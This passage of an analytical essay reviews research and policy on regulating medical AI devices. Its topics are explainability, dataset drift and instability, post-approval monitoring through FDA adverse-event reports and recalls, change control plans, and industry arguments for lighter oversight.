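Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, share the doubts about after-the-fact explanations but challenge the priority some writers give to accuracy. An accurate prediction helps patients only if doctors respond to it well. Doctors may ignore or misuse a black box, so a less accurate model they understand could leave patients healthier. Babic's group also thinks a device's value depends on its users, so the two sides mainly disagree about how often a black box will do better in practice. Trials that measure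 patients' health as well as predictive accuracy could settle this for a particular device.

The most direct reply to the *Science* article is by Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts often misdescribe how they reached a judgement, but people still rely on their explanations. Scientists learn from idealised models that are false. Similarly, a rough explanation might help a doctor predict how a system's output would change with different inputs, and so judge how much weight to give that output.

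### Clinicians with and without explanations

Experiments on whether rough explanations help doctors have so far had mixed results. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI highlighted the areas behind its prediction than when it gave no explanation. Explanations also made experts more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In other studies they cite, explanations sometimes made people more inclined to follow the AI uncritically, or made the human and the AI perform worse together. One found that explanations with no content could inspire about as much trust as real ones.

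*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of an expert group convened by the UK's medical devices regulator, the MHRA. In a pilot study, explanations of individual predictions increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy overall, but the group was concerned that clinicians would rely too heavily on the AI. It concluded that explanation methods are crucial for safe medical AI and that users need training. The gain in accuracy supports that view, but the gain in trust does so only if clinicians trusted the AI more when it was right.

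The group also compared three models for predicting heart attacks, using 22 variables from 10,000 artificial patient records. On the accuracy measure used in the mammogram study, a neural network scored 0.80, logistic regression (a simple, interpretable model) scored 0.90, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.96. The neural network, which the group treated as the black box in need of explanation, was the least accurate. This supports Babic and Cohen's view that developers shouldn't use a neural network by default.

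If explanations make radiologists more accurate, they pass the *Science* paper's own test of performance in the hands of users, even if they match the model only loosely. That would be a good reason to include them in a particular device, but the results vary too much to justify requiring them in every device.

### What EU law requires

Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) say in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a cautious reading of EU and US policy makes explainability central. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and scholars have long disputed whether that amounts to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it does, in a case about a customer a phone company rejected after an automated credit check. People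 are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and giving them a complex formula is not enough.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers significant decisions in listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and emergency triage, but not ordinary diagnostic software. A separate provision requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output.

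None of these rules prescribes a method such as LIME. The court's words "actually applied" are close to Babic and Cohen's demand for real reasons, and an approximation that misdescribed the model might not meet that standard. But the court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result, which a company can find out by rerunning a black box with altered data.

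## Monitoring medical algorithms after approval

Regulators who judge a medical algorithm by its performance also have to ask how long it will keep performing well. Developers can retrain an algorithm on new data after approval, whereas a drug's formula stays the same. In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) call this the "update problem": whether a regulator should authorise only the version it reviewed or an algorithm that may change in use.

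### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA calls an algorithm locked if it always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new patients. In 2020 all the AI software the FDA had authorised as a medical device was locked, and changing it would probably have required another review. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that makers therefore had good reason to leave their software alone. A review costs money, and asking for an update draws attention to the weaknesses of the version on sale.

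In April 2019 the FDA proposed a way to let some algorithms change after approval. Babic, Gerke and colleagues replied that choosing between locked and adaptive algorithms does not address the main risks, because an algorithm can start to fail even if nobody changes it. They wanted regulators to ask whether an algorithm is reliable on new data and whether it treats similar patients similarly. The problems that can arise are concept drift, covariate shift and instability.

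Concept drift is a change in the relationship between patients' features and the outcome the algorithm predicts. In April 2020, for example, the University of Michigan Hospital had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert because it had begun to raise false alarms. The model had learned to associate fever with bacterial sepsis, and the pandemic had changed that relationship.

In covariate shift, only the mix of patients changes. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, imagine a diabetes model trained on obese younger men and then used on older men who are not obese. The model can do worse on the older men even if diabetes is equally common in both groups. A model learns an approximation that fits best where it had the most data, just as a straight line can match a curve over a short stretch and miss it further along.

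(Their example of concept drift is less clear. They move a tool from New York, where the commonest chronic conditions are high cholesterol and hypertension, to California, where they are obesity and heart disease. That sounds more like covariate shift, unless the conditions also have different effects in the two states.)

An unstable algorithm gives very different outputs for similar patients. Computer scientists express stability as a Lipschitz condition:

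|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′).

Here f(x) and f(x′) are the outputs for two patients, d is the distance between the patients, and K is a fixed number. If K is 2 and two patients are 0.01 apart, their predicted risks can differ by at most 0.02. The paper's example is a skin cancer model that relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it, and so wrongly flags more harmless moles on pale patients. Photographs of pale and dark skin are far apart pixel by pixel, so if d compares pixels, this model could satisfy the condition and still treat two medically similar patients differently. Someone therefore has to decide which differences are medically relevant before choosing how to measure d.

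### Continuous monitoring

Locking an algorithm prevents none of these problems. Babic and his co-authors therefore want regulators to rely less on makers' advance plans for changes and more on continuous monitoring alongside the makers. Regulators could inspect how hospitals use the software and look for shifts in how often doctors choose each treatment. They could also have makers retrain the model on different parts of the data, or on slightly altered data, to see whether its predictions remain stable.

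Monitoring is difficult when doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of sepsis, and early treatment prevents half the cases. Only 20 patients develop sepsis, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. Retraining it on those records could make it underestimate the risk for similar patients without treatment. Whoever monitors the model has to account for treatment as well as outcomes.

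Successive updates can also gradually make an algorithm less accurate, a problem known as bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software as a medical device* examines this problem. Suppose a regulator accepts any update that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the previous version. After ten updates, accuracy could fall from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the original version would prevent this. But a locked algorithm can't deteriorate this way, so the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms still matters more than a reader might conclude from the *Science* paper.

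Babic, Gerke and colleagues declared that Gerke and Cohen had received support from a research programme on biomedical innovation law. The Novo Nordisk Foundation funds the programme, which they describe as scientifically independent. Cohen had also advised the drug company Otsuka on the ethics of Abilify MyCite, a pill with a sensor that records when a patient takes it. They declared no other competing interests. Neither connection is an obvious motive for the paper's conclusion, which would subject manufacturers to more scrutiny.

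### The system around the software

In the 2020 paper, the same four authors argue that regulators should assess the whole system in which people use an algorithm, including the staff who enter the data, the doctors who respond to the output and the insurers who decide what to pay for. As a warning, they cite computer-aided detection for mammograms. US public insurance offered financial incentives for its use in the early 2000s, but a later study found that doctors did no better with it, and in some ways did worse.

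Babic and his co-authors also discuss an FDA example in which a company retrains an algorithm that warns doctors when a patient is about to become unstable. The new version is as accurate as the old one and gives its warning 15 minutes earlier, but doctors who see nothing wrong during that time may start to ignore the alarm. Insurers can also affect how a device is used. A regulator might approve a device because doctors can overrule it, then find that they rarely do because the insurer pays only for what the device recommends.

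A full system approach might mean authorising an algorithm for one hospital at a time, with named users, and reviewing the decision regularly. Gerke and colleagues compare this to how Britain's fertility regulator licenses individual clinics for mitochondrial replacement and then approves each patient's treatment. They admit it is not feasible for medical AI. Regulators lack the expertise and resources, face political obstacles, and cannot easily control human behaviour. The FDA might need new legal powers, and it has traditionally avoided regulating the practice of medicine. Too much regulation could also hold back innovation.

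They suggest smaller steps, such as fuller tests of how doctors and nurses react to an algorithm, trials in the settings where hospitals plan to use it, and compulsory training. The FDA had already required a training programme for IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease.

If they are right about how much depends on the setting, national approval gives any one hospital little information, and hospitals will have to do much of the checking themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres build for their own use. He thinks these models need some regulation, but not the same regulation as commercial devices.

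Apps sold directly to consumers have no doctor between the algorithm and the patient. In a 2021 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Babic and three co-authors argue that regulators should treat these apps differently from tools for clinicians, because many users are anxious about their health and unused to statistics. The four also worry about the cost of false alarms to health systems. If a million people each took the test from the earlier Bayes' rule example once, it would correctly flag 9,000 and wrongly flag about 89,000. People can also use an app every week, which gives it many more chances to be wrong.

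### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA's main tool for tracking devices on the market is MAUDE, its public database of adverse event reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. Babic and colleagues examined the reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, in what they describe as the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors such devices after approval. Their dataset covers 823 devices and 943 reports. Of the reports, 857 (91%) are classed as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and 2 as deaths.

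Both deaths involved users of the Dario blood glucose monitor, which consumers buy directly. In one case, the family later clarified that the death was unrelated to the device. In the other, the user's husband mentioned her many health problems, and nothing suggested that the device was involved. One of the injuries involved a patient whose heart scan analysis was wrongly reported as negative. The manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

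The reports also omit much information. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, though 90% of reports on devices in general omit it too. The date is missing from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% for devices in general. The paper also states that 73% don't show whether the reporter was a health professional, but its own counts, 509 blank entries and 101 marked "No information", add up to 610, or 65%. Either figure is well above the 43% for devices in general, so the discrepancy doesn't change the paper's conclusion.

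A more important discrepancy concerns how concentrated the reports are. According to the paper, fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the AI reports, against about 85% for other devices, a difference it calls surprising. But the four largest product codes in its table hold 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. A product code is a type of device and can cover several products, so no four devices could account for more than that. The reports are concentrated, with 594 of them about just two products, the Dario monitor and a machine that identifies microbes, but the table doesn't support the claim that reports are so much more concentrated for AI devices than for others.

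The database also cannot show which devices are dangerous, because nobody knows how often people use them. The Dario monitor has 275 reports, some of them about users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. A platform for monitoring patients remotely has only two, but both describe a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. If patients had used the monitor a million times and hospitals had used the platform a thousand times, the platform would have about seven times as many reports per use. A device may also have many reports because its manufacturer is conscientious about filing them.

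### Faults that no single case reveals

Even complete and accurate reports would miss some of the most important faults. If an algorithm gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that doesn't indicate a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong, because about 80 should be ill, give or take 4 or so. Even then, each of the 70 healthy patients, considered alone, could be due to chance. The algorithm's Brier score, an average penalty for inaccurate predictions, is 0.46, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving everyone a 50% chance.

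Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every quarter if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use. Manufacturers would also compare pairs of similar patients to look for instability and assess performance in different demographic groups. The proposed schedule is quarterly because the FDA was updating MAUDE every three months.

They concede that the mix of patients can change without a manufacturer noticing. A notice of known changes would also not reveal the fault in the example of the 100 patients. To find that fault, someone has to compare the predictions with the patients' eventual diagnoses, which hospitals are more likely to have than manufacturers. The proposal will therefore work much better if hospitals have to share their results.

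The authors also support Gerke's idea of labels like those on food, which would explain how to use a device and which patients its makers tested it on. If a label says the makers tested a device on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a clinic treating young Black women in California will know to be careful. A label can't show that drift has happened, but it could reduce user errors, which the authors found had led to many of the reports they read.

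### Clinical studies and recalls

Recalls are another way to identify devices with problems. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found that makers had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% for those without one, and 7.2% for those where this information was missing.

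The difference shrinks after adjusting for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The true values probably lie between 1.2% and 12.7% with a study and between 1.6% and 16.8% without one (95% credible intervals). This analysis is therefore weak evidence that clinical testing prevents recalls. The evidence is clearer that devices combining software with hardware are recalled more often than software alone.

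Their data support Babic and colleagues' doubts about adverse event reports. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had neither a matching report in MAUDE nor a matching safety notice in the 18 European countries the researchers searched. The researchers matched records by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. Even so, a regulator who waited for such reports would probably have had no warning of many of the recalls.

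### Current FDA policy

The FDA has dealt with the update problem mainly through advance plans, an approach the *Science* paper recommended it rely on less. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks makers to describe the changes they plan, how they will develop and test them, and what effects they expect. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again. For example, a plan might say that the maker will retrain a model on images from new scanners and release it only if it misses no more tumours than before. Some other changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Such guidance is not legally binding.

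The FDA has been slower to set out how makers should monitor performance. In September 2025 it asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use and to detect changes, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives was still unfinished in October 2026. The journalist Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that completing it was among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that includes questions about monitoring.

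In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for adverse event reports on all the products it regulates, and said it would replace the MAUDE database in May. Chen (2026), in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Guide*, a trade guide from June, describes the new system as the main public source of reports on devices. The system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, so they can be found sooner, but a report on one patient still can't show that an algorithm is miscalibrated.

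### The case for lighter oversight

Slow approval can also harm patients, who may go without a device that would have helped them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly judged rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. It supports judging a device's risk by how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

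Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells AI for radiology, made a more specific proposal in October 2025. It asked the FDA to let makers that already had clearance for certain kinds of radiology software release more products of the same kind without a new review. In return, they would monitor the products on the market, train users and be open about how the products work. The company has an obvious interest in this change, but its argument deserves an answer. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* says that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and that AI assists with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks.

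The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption in April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency did not accept that radiologists would readily notice when a product went wrong. For instance, if software flags a possible cancer on a mammogram, a doctor often can't tell whether it is right without a biopsy. This is close to Babic and colleagues' point about single cases, and a good reason not to let monitoring replace review before sale. The radiologists' society RSNA objected that the exemption would also have covered entirely new products.

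The FDA suggested that makers use change control plans instead. Harrison.ai replied that these don't solve its main problem, the amount of evidence the agency demands. Over several years, the FDA had put every application for one type of radiology software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. The company thinks this shows that the demands should be reconsidered, while the FDA thinks it shows that a maker with one clearance can't be trusted to test the next product properly, but the holds alone aren't enough to establish which is right.

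Harrison.ai also favours testing the software alone instead of running many of the studies in which doctors read scans with its help. Such tests would be cheaper and faster, and might be enough for a minor update. But they would not have revealed the problem with computer-aided mammography, which lay in how doctors used it.
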